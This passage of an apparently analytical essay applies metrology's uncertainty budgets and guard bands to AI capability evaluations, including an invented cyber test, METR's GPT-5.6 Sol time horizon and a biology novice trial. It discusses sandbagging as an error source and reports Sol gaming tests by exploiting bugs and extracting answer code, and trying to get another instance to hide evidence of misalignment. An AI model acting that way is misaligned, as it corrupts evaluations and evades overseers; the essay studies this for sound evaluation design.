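| Root-sum-of-squares, with uniform ranges | 47 + 1.645 × 5.4 | 56% |
| Total analytical error | 52 + 1.645 × 5.0 | 60% |
| Worst case: straight addition | 52 + 1.645 × 8.6 | 66% |

The last two start from 52% because they use the upper ends of both unresolved ranges. The 5.0 is the root-sum-of-squares of the first four rows of the budget, and the 8.6 is their plain sum. Even 66% is not an absolute limit, because a normally distributed error has no maximum.

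Only the naive bound is below the 50% threshold. The other three depend on the unresolved ranges, which the developer could dispute because they are partly guesses. Without those ranges, the bound would still be 42 + 1.645 × 5.0, or 50.2%. The claim therefore fails narrowly at 95% confidence, even with only the measured corrections and a proper treatment of random variation.

Adding more tasks would not be enough to support the claim, even though random variation accounts for about two thirds of the total variance. If an unlimited supply of tasks and scaffolds removed the first row and left the others unchanged, the combined uncertainty would still be 3.2 points and the bound 52%. The evaluator would also have to narrow the unresolved ranges, for instance by running the model to 100 million tokens, and the results might raise the estimate instead of lowering it.

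Simulating this budget gives the same 56% bound as the normal formula, because the uniform ranges are small compared with the random variation. With a lopsided error, the two methods can give different bounds. Suppose the hypothetical evaluator believed there was a 10% chance that some untried scaffold would add 30 points, about the difference that Bjarnason and colleagues found between two scaffolds for Devstral-2, and a 90% chance that none would add anything. The average gain is still 3 points, so the estimate stays at 47%. The normal formula would put the bound at 64%, but a simulation would put it at 74%. The scaffold adds its 30 points in a tenth of the draws, and those results are centred on 74%, so about half of them, or 5% of all draws, are higher than that.

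### How double counting arises

A budget counts an error twice when two rows include the same cause. This easily happens with measured scatter. If the evaluator had estimated run variation by pooling the runs from both scaffolds, the estimate would already include some of the difference between scaffolds, and a separate scaffold term would add it again. A budget can also count the same gain as both a correction and an uncertainty. If an evaluator added 5 points for the extra tokens up to 50 million, but still listed the full gain from 10 to 100 million as an unresolved range, the budget would count the gain from 10 to 50 million twice.

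The two unresolved ranges in the invented budget may also include some of the same gain. If the whole token gain were part of the elicitation gain, the combined range would be 0 to +6 points instead of 0 to +10, and the bound would fall from 56% to 54%.

Rows that describe a model's behaviour in tests are especially likely to overlap. For example, separate allowances for sandbagging and for the Evaluation Differential would count the same withheld ability twice. Fine-tuning can remove refusals and sandbagging together, so an evaluator can't count the resulting gain under both. Evaluators can check for overlap by asking, for each pair of rows, whether removing the cause of one would shrink the other.

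Double counting usually makes an upper bound too cautious. This is a problem even in a safety evaluation, because it directs money toward reducing the wrong source of error and gives the developer a good reason to dispute the total.

### Errors on errors

So far we have treated the standard uncertainty in every row as known, but many of these values are rough. For example, the invented scaffold term is based on an assumed spread of 3 points.

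When the uncertainty comes from repeated readings, statisticians usually replace the normal curve with the wider t-distribution. JCGM (2012), a companion to the GUM on deciding whether an item meets a requirement, gives the example of a laboratory that tests for nandrolone, a banned growth promoter in livestock. Because the laboratory estimates its standard deviation from ten samples, it multiplies that estimate by 1.83 instead of the normal curve's 1.645 to reach 95% confidence. With only two readings, the multiplier would be 6.3.

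Particle physicists have a method for systematic errors, which may have been estimated without repeated readings. *Impact of errors-on-errors on the PDF determination from combined HERA data* (Canonero, Cowan and colleagues, 2026) gives each systematic error a second parameter ε, the relative uncertainty of its stated size. An ε of 0.3 means the size is known to about 30%. If the size comes from n independent readings, ε is 1/√(2(n − 1)), which is 0.24 for ten readings and 0.7 for two.

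The parameter changes how a statistical fit treats large errors. In an ordinary fit, supposing that a systematic error lies b standard uncertainties from its best estimate adds a penalty of b². Canonero and colleagues replace this with

(1 + 1/(2ε²)) ln(1 + 2ε²b²),

which is close to b² when ε is small and grows much more slowly when ε is large. For b = 3 the ordinary penalty is 9. With ε at 1/√2, the value for two readings, it is 2 ln 10, or 4.6, which is what the ordinary penalty would be for an error of only 2.1 standard uncertainties. Errors far larger than the stated size therefore become much more plausible.

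Canonero and colleagues tried this on 1,145 measurements from the HERA particle collider, which physicists use to work out how a proton's momentum divides among its quarks and gluons. The data and the theory disagree by more than the stated errors allow. The usual measure of disagreement, χ², was 1,363, when about 1,131 would be normal. To find the largest plausible effect, the team set ε to 0.6 for those of the 169 correlated errors where it made the most difference. Doing this for seven errors together reduced χ² to 1,306, with one error accounting for most of the improvement. Some intervals widened by up to about 25%, but the central values hardly moved.

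An AI evaluator can use the parameter but not all of the method. The physicists had over a thousand measurements and a theory linking them, so an underestimated error could show up as a disagreement. The invented evaluation has one score and no theory that predicts it, so the data would not show if the allowance for untried elicitation was too small. The central value may also be less stable than in the physicists' case. Canonero and colleagues attribute the stability they found to discrepancies being spread over many measurements, whereas the doubtful errors in the invented budget nearly all act in the same direction.

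A simple substitute is to change the least reliable sizes one at a time and recalculate. If the spread between scaffolds is 10 points instead of 3, the bound in the invented example rises from 56% to 61%. If untried elicitation could add as much as 12 points instead of 6, the estimate rises to 50% and the bound to 60%. Publishing these variants shows readers which guess affects the result most.

### Adding a possible sandbagger

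The 56% bound assumes that the model did not sandbag. After the sandbagging tests in the invented evaluation, the probability that it did was still 4.3%, or 7.2% if the detector was as weak as the evidence allowed. There is no estimate of how much ability a sandbagging model would have hidden, so a bound that holds in every case has to allow for a true rate of 100%.

Let π be the probability of sandbagging. The true rate exceeds some level b either because the model is sandbagging, or because it is honest and the ordinary errors in the budget are large. The 95% bound is the value of b at which these possibilities together have a probability of 5%:

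π + (1 − π) × P(honest rate > b) = 0.05.

With π at 4.3%, sandbagging accounts for most of the allowed 5%. The probability that the honest rate exceeds the bound can then be only 0.8%, which requires 2.42 standard uncertainties instead of 1.645. The bound is therefore 47 + 2.42 × 5.4, or 60%.

The probability of sandbagging, π, is 7.2%, which alone exceeds the permitted 5%, so no value of b below 100% satisfies the equation, however precise the rest of the budget. If a sandbagger's true rate were equally likely to lie anywhere from 47% to 100%, the bound would be 64%, but it would depend entirely on that assumption about models nobody has observed.

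The bound jumps from 64% at π = 4.9% to 100% at π = 5%, partly because it is a 95% bound. A 90% bound would be 57% even at π = 7.2%. The probability that the model is above the threshold changes much more gradually. It is 29% if sandbagging is impossible, at most 32% at π = 4.3%, and at most 34% at π = 7.2%. A regulator deciding about a fixed threshold would probably learn more from these three probabilities than from the bound, but they are no more reliable than π.

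### From a total to a decision

JCGM defines a decision rule as the documented link between a measurement and an action. The simplest rule is simple acceptance, under which an item passes if its measured value is within the limit. Metrologists also call this shared risk, because the producer and consumer both bear the consequences of mistakes. When the measured value is very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision is about 50%.

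A guard band is a margin between the limit on the true value and the limit on the measured value. Under guarded acceptance, an item must pass by at least the width of the band. A common width is 2u, where u is the standard uncertainty. If the errors are normally distributed, this width keeps the chance that an accepted item's true value is over the limit to at most 2.3%. Guarded rejection puts the margin on the other side of the limit, for cases where an authority needs clear evidence before it acts. JCGM's example is a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, the police need a reading of about 107 km/h.

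In the invented evaluation, an estimate of 47% passes or fails depending on the rule. The last column shows the chance that the true rate is over 50% when the estimate equals the highest passing value.

| Rule | Highest estimate that passes | Estimate of 47% | Chance of a wrong pass at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 50% | Passes | 50% |
| Guarded acceptance, band of 1.645u | 41% | Fails | 5% |
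| Guarded acceptance, band of 2u | 39% | Fails | 2.3% |
| Guarded rejection, band of 1.645u | 59% | Passes | 95% |

This choice determines who has the burden of proof. Courts give a driver the benefit of the doubt because they most want to avoid a wrongful penalty. A developer that wants to skip safeguards is claiming that doing so is safe, and outsiders bear most of the harm if the claim is wrong, so guarded acceptance seems more suitable. With the invented budget's shifts and a band of 1.645u, the raw score would have to be 32% or lower to pass, so the actual score of 38% would fail.

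Simple acceptance can be reasonable when uncertainty is small. Under one rule in legal metrology, an instrument can pass on its measured error alone, but only if twice the standard uncertainty is no more than a third of the permitted error. A regulator of AI could similarly set a maximum uncertainty for comparing a score directly with a threshold. This would give developers a reason to pay for better evaluations, a reason they lack if an imprecise result counts as a pass.

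Guard bands of 1.645u or 2u assume roughly symmetrical errors around a corrected estimate. Many capability tests only ever reveal a minimum. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this case. Their tests can miss a danger but never report one that is absent, and the estimate is the highest level of danger that any test detects. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with sensitivity r, a model whose true level is y has a probability of

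1 − exp(−r(y − a))

of triggering an alarm set at level a. Far from the bottom of the scale, the average shortfall of the estimate is about 1/r.

If a test can only underestimate how dangerous a model is, a model exactly at the alarm level has no chance of triggering the alarm. Suppose the shortfall is exponentially distributed with an average of 5 points on some scale of danger, and a regulator wants at least a 95% chance of catching any model that reaches 50. The alarm has to be set 15 points lower, at 35, because the chance of a shortfall greater than 15 points is exp(−3), or about 5%. A guard band of two standard deviations, or 10 points, would catch a model at 50 only 86% of the time. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators will usually find it hard to measure a test's sensitivity accurately, and they assume that danger lies on a single scale. Even with these limitations, the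 calculation shows why it is risky to take a guard band from physical metrology without checking the shape of the error distribution.

JCGM's method also requires a probability distribution for the measured quantity, or at least a best estimate and an interval with a stated probability. The invented evaluation fails this condition because its sandbagging row has neither. A guard band can cover the other rows, but the evaluator has to state the assumption about sandbagging separately.

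### Safety margins in the EU Code and at OpenAI

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, requires a safety margin from developers of the most advanced models who sign it. They must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a margin that is appropriate for that risk and takes account of three kinds of uncertainty:

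- changes in the source of the risk, such as gains in capability after the assessment;
- limits of the assessment itself, such as under-elicitation or the historical accuracy of similar assessments;
- failures of safeguards, for example because users get round them.

The chapter sets no numerical margin and no method for finding one. It also allows developers to express risk in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", and a margin on a verbal scale is hard for anyone else to check. A signatory has to describe its margins in a report to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. The completed budget could supply much of that description. For example, it could show that the justification holds only if the model withheld less than a stated number of points.

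An uncertainty budget covers only the second item on the list, so the invented guard band of 8.9 points would be a minimum under the Code. When adding the other items, the evaluator must avoid counting anything twice. The invented measurand already allows for three months of attackers' work on a better scaffold, so an allowance for later improvements should begin after those three months. The Code also refers to historical accuracy, which few budgets use as evidence. A developer that compared its past estimates with what users later achieved would have data on how far off its uncertainty estimates had been.

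OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, relates the company's practices to the Code and to California law. It has sections on risk acceptance and on tiers for cyber offence, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

OpenAI applied that framework to an uncertain result when it assessed Astra, then an unreleased model. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The assessment was preliminary and OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI still paused work on Astra that did not meet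 stricter security requirements. It had taken the same approach to biology in 2025.

A developer that acts when it cannot rule out a capability is using a form of guarded acceptance, because it has to show that the model is below the threshold before treating it as safe. However, the width of the guard band is a matter of judgement. According to Help Net Security, a model is Critical if it can independently find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. This definition contains no score from which an evaluator could subtract 8.9 points. "Cannot rule out" might mean a 5% chance or a 40% chance, and two careful evaluators with the same evidence could disagree about whether the phrase applies.

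Later proposals from OpenAI would make the threshold more numerical. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company wants developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI favours basing the levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other evaluations. A developer can measure perplexity on a very large amount of text, so random variation would be small. Most of the uncertainty would be in how perplexity relates to danger. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Missing these gains is a form of elicitation shortfall, which a guard band based on the precision of the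 perplexity figure would not cover.

### The cost of false alarms

A guard band lowers the risk of passing a dangerous model but raises the risk of stopping a safe one. The table shows how often each rule would flag a model in the invented evaluation, assuming that estimates scatter around the true rate with a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

| True success rate | Flagged under simple acceptance | Flagged with a band of 1.645u |
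|---|---|---|
| 30% | under 0.1% | 2% |
| 40% | 3% | 42% |
| 45% | 18% | 76% |
| 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 55% | 82% | 99.5% |

The guard band would stop about three quarters of models whose true rate is 45%, even though these are below the threshold. But it would miss only one in 200 models whose true rate is 55%, compared with nearly one in five under simple acceptance. The only way to lower both error rates at once is to reduce the uncertainty.

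Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the model is above the threshold, M the cost of missing a dangerous model and F the cost of a false alarm. Adding safeguards has the lower expected cost if pM > (1 − p)F, or

M/F > (1 − p)/p.

At p = 29%, safeguards are worth adding if a miss is more than about 2.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. A rule that demands 95% confidence that the model is below the threshold implies a ratio of 19. Choosing a confidence level therefore also means choosing how much worse to treat a miss than a false alarm, even if nobody discusses it. A ratio of 19 may be far too low for a capability that could lead to mass deaths and may be too high for one that mainly makes ordinary fraud cheaper.

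The formula also shows that a high enough probability of sandbagging makes the model's score irrelevant to the decision. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and any sandbagger would be over the threshold, a 7.2% chance of sandbagging is enough to justify safeguards even for a model that failed every task. Better sandbagging tests would then be more useful than better cyber tasks.

In practice, false alarms disrupt AI development, though the published figures are incomplete. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of training, kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold and left many Astra-related and cyber-related research workloads suspended. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring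 at about 20%. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements slow model releases. These disruptions came from a general tightening that also followed the Hugging Face break-in, so nobody can attribute them all to the uncertainty about Astra.

A developer that is more cautious than its competitors also puts itself at a disadvantage that no single evaluation shows. According to InfoCom, OpenAI said that pausing its most capable models had hurt its competitive position, and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI argues for common standards partly for that reason. The argument is self-interested but sound on competition. If every developer had to use the same guard band, a wide one would delay them all, and no developer could gain by choosing a narrower one. Defenders and other users would still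 lose out while they waited for a safe model.

The alarm over Astra turned out to be correct. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the Critical threshold. One correct alarm is weak evidence of how often such alarms are false, because a rule that flagged every model would also have flagged Astra.

False alarms do less harm if the first response is easy to reverse. JCGM notes that the options after a measurement can include measuring again, and in its nandrolone example a suspicious sample goes to a confirmatory test before anyone takes further action. OpenAI similarly imposed restrictions in August and made its final classification in September. In the invented evaluation, an estimate between 41% and 59% does not prove whether the model is below or above the threshold. A regulator could require restricted access for models in that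 range while the evaluator runs the remaining tasks to 100 million tokens and fine-tunes a copy. The regulator would then not have to base a final decision on the estimate of 47%, though the developer would lose some weeks if the model proved safe.

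## Two published measurements examined as budgets

The invented evaluation had a figure or a guess for every source of error except sandbagging. Published evaluations usually leave more sources of error unestimated. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 supported a judgement about whether the model could automate AI research, and a laboratory trial published in February 2026 measured how much AI models helped novices with biology. Both reported their sampling error carefully, but other errors matter more to the decisions they inform.

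### The 50% time horizon

METR measures models by their 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A 12-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed were skilled but new to each project, and someone doing similar work in their own job would probably need less time.

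The suite contains about 230 software tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR usually runs a model six to eight times on each. It then fits the curve

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)),

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task and σ is the S-shaped function used in item response theory. The fit finds the values of h and β that make the model's results most probable, with less weight per task for large families. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR takes difficulty from human times instead of inferring it from the models' own results, which partly meets Voudouris and colleagues' demand for an independent measure of difficulty.

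METR calculates the confidence interval by resampling the task families, then the tasks within them, then the attempts, and refitting the curve each time. The interval therefore includes the variation between tasks, which many published error bars omit. That variation is large. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

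Shallow curves make the horizon sensitive to small errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. At that slope, doubling the length of a task lowers the predicted success rate only from 50% to 40%. An error of 10 percentage points in the success rate on long tasks could therefore double or halve the horizon. One of the measure's designers, writing for METR (2026), thinks many people overstate its precision.

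### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored the runs with cheating.

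| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Runs dropped | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Success | Over 270 | None reported |

Ratios are the natural way to compare these figures because the curve uses the logarithm of task length. Under the standard rule, the top of the interval is 3.5 times the estimate. Scoring the cheating as success multiplies the estimate by at least 24. On the logarithmic scale, the standard uncertainty from sampling is ln(40/5)/3.92, or 0.53. Changing the rule moves the result by ln(270/11.3), or 3.2, which is six times as much. More runs would not reduce this difference. Dropping the cheating runs also increases the sampling error, because it leaves several informative long tasks with no data.

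The rules differ in what they assume Sol would have done if it had been unable to cheat. Scoring cheating as failure assumes it would never have solved the task, and scoring it as success assumes it always would have. Dropping the runs assumes it would have done as well as in comparable honest runs, which is unlikely if it cheated mainly when a task was too hard for it.

Scoring every doubtful run as a failure and then as a success resembles Manski's worst-case bounds for missing answers. However, the resulting horizons are not strict limits, because extra successes can lower a fitted horizon. When METR (2026) replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper.

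Unlike sandbagging, cheating has an observable indicator. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review them. This identified the affected runs, but a correction also requires knowing how they would have ended without the cheating. An evaluator could find out by closing the loopholes and rerunning the same tasks, as in the control experiments for computing budget and contamination. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions influences how often models cheat, so rewording them might also help. It reported no such rerun for Sol and did not consider any of the three figures robust.

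METR probably did not find all the cheating either. OpenAI had told it of incidents in which the model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was reassured that the bad behaviour it knew of was fairly overt, since this suggested that more dangerous tendencies would also have been noticed. As with sandbagging, though, the cases reviewers caught are weak evidence about any they missed. If they missed some, even 11.3 hours could be too high.

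### Modelling assumptions and the shortage of long tasks

METR's study of its own modelling assumptions appeared in March 2026, before the Sol evaluation. It focused on Opus 4.6, whose horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes was close to Sol's 11.3 hours. METR had just removed a penalty on steep slopes that had mistakenly made every fitted curve too shallow. This correction shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

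The shape of the fitted curve also affects the estimated horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten it and lengthen the 50% horizon. Reasonable alternatives to this curve gave horizons up to 35% shorter. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit.

Using only the private tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from the model's high scores on a few public research tasks. A drop like this would normally suggest contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the result mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect a horizon.

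The task lengths are uncertain. In January, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of 8 hours or longer and had measured human times for only five of them. The rest relied on estimates, and METR calculates that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that look longest are more likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated, so the errors don't simply cancel. METR tried to correct for this with SIMEX, which adds further noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizon changes and extrapolates back to zero noise. The correction reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

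An evaluator shouldn't add the 35% for the curve to the 36% for the task lengths, because the SIMEX correction removed most of the effect of choosing another curve. After the correction, four different curves gave horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. The same proportional correction would put Sol's 11.3 hours at roughly 6.5 to 7.5 hours. METR points out that reasonable changes to the analysis generally leave the result inside the confidence interval. But nearly all of these changes shorten the 50% horizon of recent models, so a budget should treat them as possible directional biases rather than as extra scatter.

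Estimates of very long horizons rest on almost no data. None of the suite's tasks takes more than 30 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 71-hour and 270-hour figures are both extrapolations beyond the longest task. Adding long tasks helps. When METR increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But models improved faster than the suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

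### Other evidence about Sol

METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the developer. METR had used the same kind of indirect evidence for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It gave no probability that its judgement about Sol was wrong.

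Later results seem to support it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's updated measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

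If a working week is 40 hours, a model on the same trend about ten weeks before Astra would have had a horizon of roughly 25 hours. This rough estimate relies on a second-hand report, but it is much closer to 11.3 hours than to 270. A limited search found no revised figure for Sol, although the update may contain one.

Horizons may also overstate what models can do in real work. In the November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 13% of its own four-to-eight-hour research tasks in March and 35% in October. An 11-hour horizon implies a success rate above 50% on tasks of that length. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like these that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate how long a research task models can handle. The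 two kinds of task are not directly comparable, because METR timed people who were new to the project. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher six hours might take a newcomer far longer.

METR's expenditure horizon gives credit for partial progress instead of scoring pass or fail. It is the budget at which a person and an AI model achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports values between $0 and $3,300 for six models trying to speed up the training of a small language model. The measure depends on an estimate that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, and METR calls that estimate very uncertain.

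METR has also published a range wider than its statistical interval. Its November report on Anthropic, described in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), found that progress on the company's own benchmark index had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was about 2, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3, presumably to allow for doubts that the index's interval leaves out. Outsiders can't check this judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. One sceptic complained that the report was "missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

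### A budget for the Sol evaluation

The measurand in this budget is how long humans take to complete the software tasks on which Sol, without cheating, would succeed half the time. "Direction" is the effect of each source of bias or uncertainty on the 11.3-hour estimate. METR did not publish the evaluation as a budget.

| Source | Direction | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tasks and runs | Either way | 5 to 40 hours (95%) | Measured |
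| Detected cheating scored as failure | Too low | 71 hours if dropped, over 270 if scored as success | Extremes measured, true effect missing |
| Undetected cheating | Too high | Unknown | Missing |
| Curve and task lengths | Probably too high | About 35–45% for Opus 4.6 | Judged, from another model |
| Public tasks | Either way | Usually 5–10%, but 40% for Opus 4.6 | Judged, from other models |
| Scaffold and token budget | Too low | Unknown | Missing |
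| Sandbagging | Too low | Unknown | Missing |
| Difference between test tasks and real research | Probably too high | Unknown | Missing |

The entry most likely to change the decision is how Sol would have done without cheating in the runs where it cheated. If it would have failed nearly all of them, the 11.3-hour estimate holds and the modelling corrections would shorten it, which strengthens METR's conclusion. If it would have succeeded in most of them, its horizon is longer than the suite can measure, and METR would have had to explain why a model that could do tasks that take people several working weeks was not close to automating research. Sandbagging would also make the estimate too low, but a model that broke the rules to raise its score was probably not trying to lower it in the same runs.

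Even an exact time horizon would not have shown whether the model had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold, because that threshold has no equivalent in hours. As with Astra, there was therefore no number to set a guard band against.

### A randomised trial with novices

The biology trial compared two groups of people, which removes some of the difficulties in the Sol evaluation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that modelled parts of a virology workflow with low-risk materials. The main outcome was completion of the three tasks that made up the core sequence.

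A difficult task or a strict assessor affects both groups, so much of the resulting bias cancels when the groups are compared. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial, and the assessors did not know which group a sample came from. After the trial ended, the team relaxed the criterion for one task, but nobody on the analysis side knew the group assignments yet, so the team could not have chosen the change to favour one group.

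In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The width comes almost entirely from the small number of completers. The variance of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76 = 0.42,

of which the group sizes account for very little. The standard uncertainty is √0.42, or 0.65, which corresponds to a factor of 1.9. Two more completers in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

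Hong and colleagues had expected completion rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI, far higher than they observed. At the expected rates, 75 people per group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the internet group's observed rate, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

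### What the trial can exclude

Whether the trial rules out an important effect depends on how a regulator defines one. The trial was designed to detect a ratio of 40.4/18.8, or 2.1, and the interval for the main outcome still includes that ratio. In absolute terms, the trial was designed to detect a gain of about 22 percentage points. An interval calculated from the two completion rates runs from about −10 to +7 points, so a gain that large is very unlikely for these participants and models. The trial would have been evidence that the models were below a threshold of a threefold increase in success, or of 10 extra percentage points, but not that they were below a threshold of a doubling.

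A ratio may be the wrong measure when success is rare, because doubling a 1 in 1,000 chance of success has very different consequences from doubling a 1 in 10 chance. But a small absolute gain can still matter if many people try. Hong and colleagues acknowledge there is no consensus on how much help to novices is meaningful.

After seeing how few people had completed the sequence, they fitted a hierarchical model to all five tasks to get more from the data, using partial pooling as HiBayES does. They estimated that AI access makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The interval for the main outcome also ends at 2.62, by coincidence. The pooled estimate treats the five tasks as examples of a wider class, but five tasks give little information about how much the effect varies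 within that class.

A modest effect on each task could compound into a large one over a sequence. If AI access independently made each of three steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, it would make completing all three nearly three times as likely (1.42³). There was no sign of this in the same statistical model, whose estimate for the core sequence was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The evidence of partial progress was better. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger and statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%). This second comparison is less reliable because the people who kept attending may differ between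 the groups in ways that randomisation no longer balances, and because the team tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests.

The trial also measured only the benefit these novices got from these models. They began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 arrived after six of the eight weeks, and Opus 4.1 in the last week. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Heavier users did not do significantly better at cell culture, but the odds ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so the trial can't exclude a substantial benefit from using the models more.

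Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. A trained biologist could do both and might gain more from the same model, or less because they already know much of the information it can provide. The trial provides no evidence either way. It also did not cover obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or joining the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk from the most advanced models.

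### A budget for the biology trial

The measurand is how much a model increases a novice's chance of completing the core sequence, which a regulator deciding about the model today would want to know. For this measurand, "direction" shows how each source affects the measured ratio of 0.79.

| Source | Direction | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few completers | Either way | 0.24 to 2.62 (95%) | Measured |
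| AI use in the internet group | Too low | 4 of 76 reported it; excluding them changed no conclusion | Measured |
| Missed sessions | Either way | 25 people counted as non-completers; mattered only for cell culture | Measured |
| Assessors' errors | Probably towards no effect | Small, since assessors did not know the groups | Judged |
| Participants' skill in using AI | Probably too low | Unknown | Missing |
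| Newer models and tools | Probably too low | Unknown | Missing |
| Steps left out of the trial | Unknown | Unknown | Missing |

Trained users have no row because they would need a different measurand and a separate trial.

The effect of newer models is the missing entry that could most easily change the decision. The trial is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. To apply that finding to a model released in late 2026, a developer would have to assume that more than a year of progress made little difference. Developers can't use better biology benchmark scores to correct for that progress, because the mid-2025 models already had high scores and the trial found little effect on completion. One trial can't show whether the gap between benchmark scores and effect on completion narrows as models improve.

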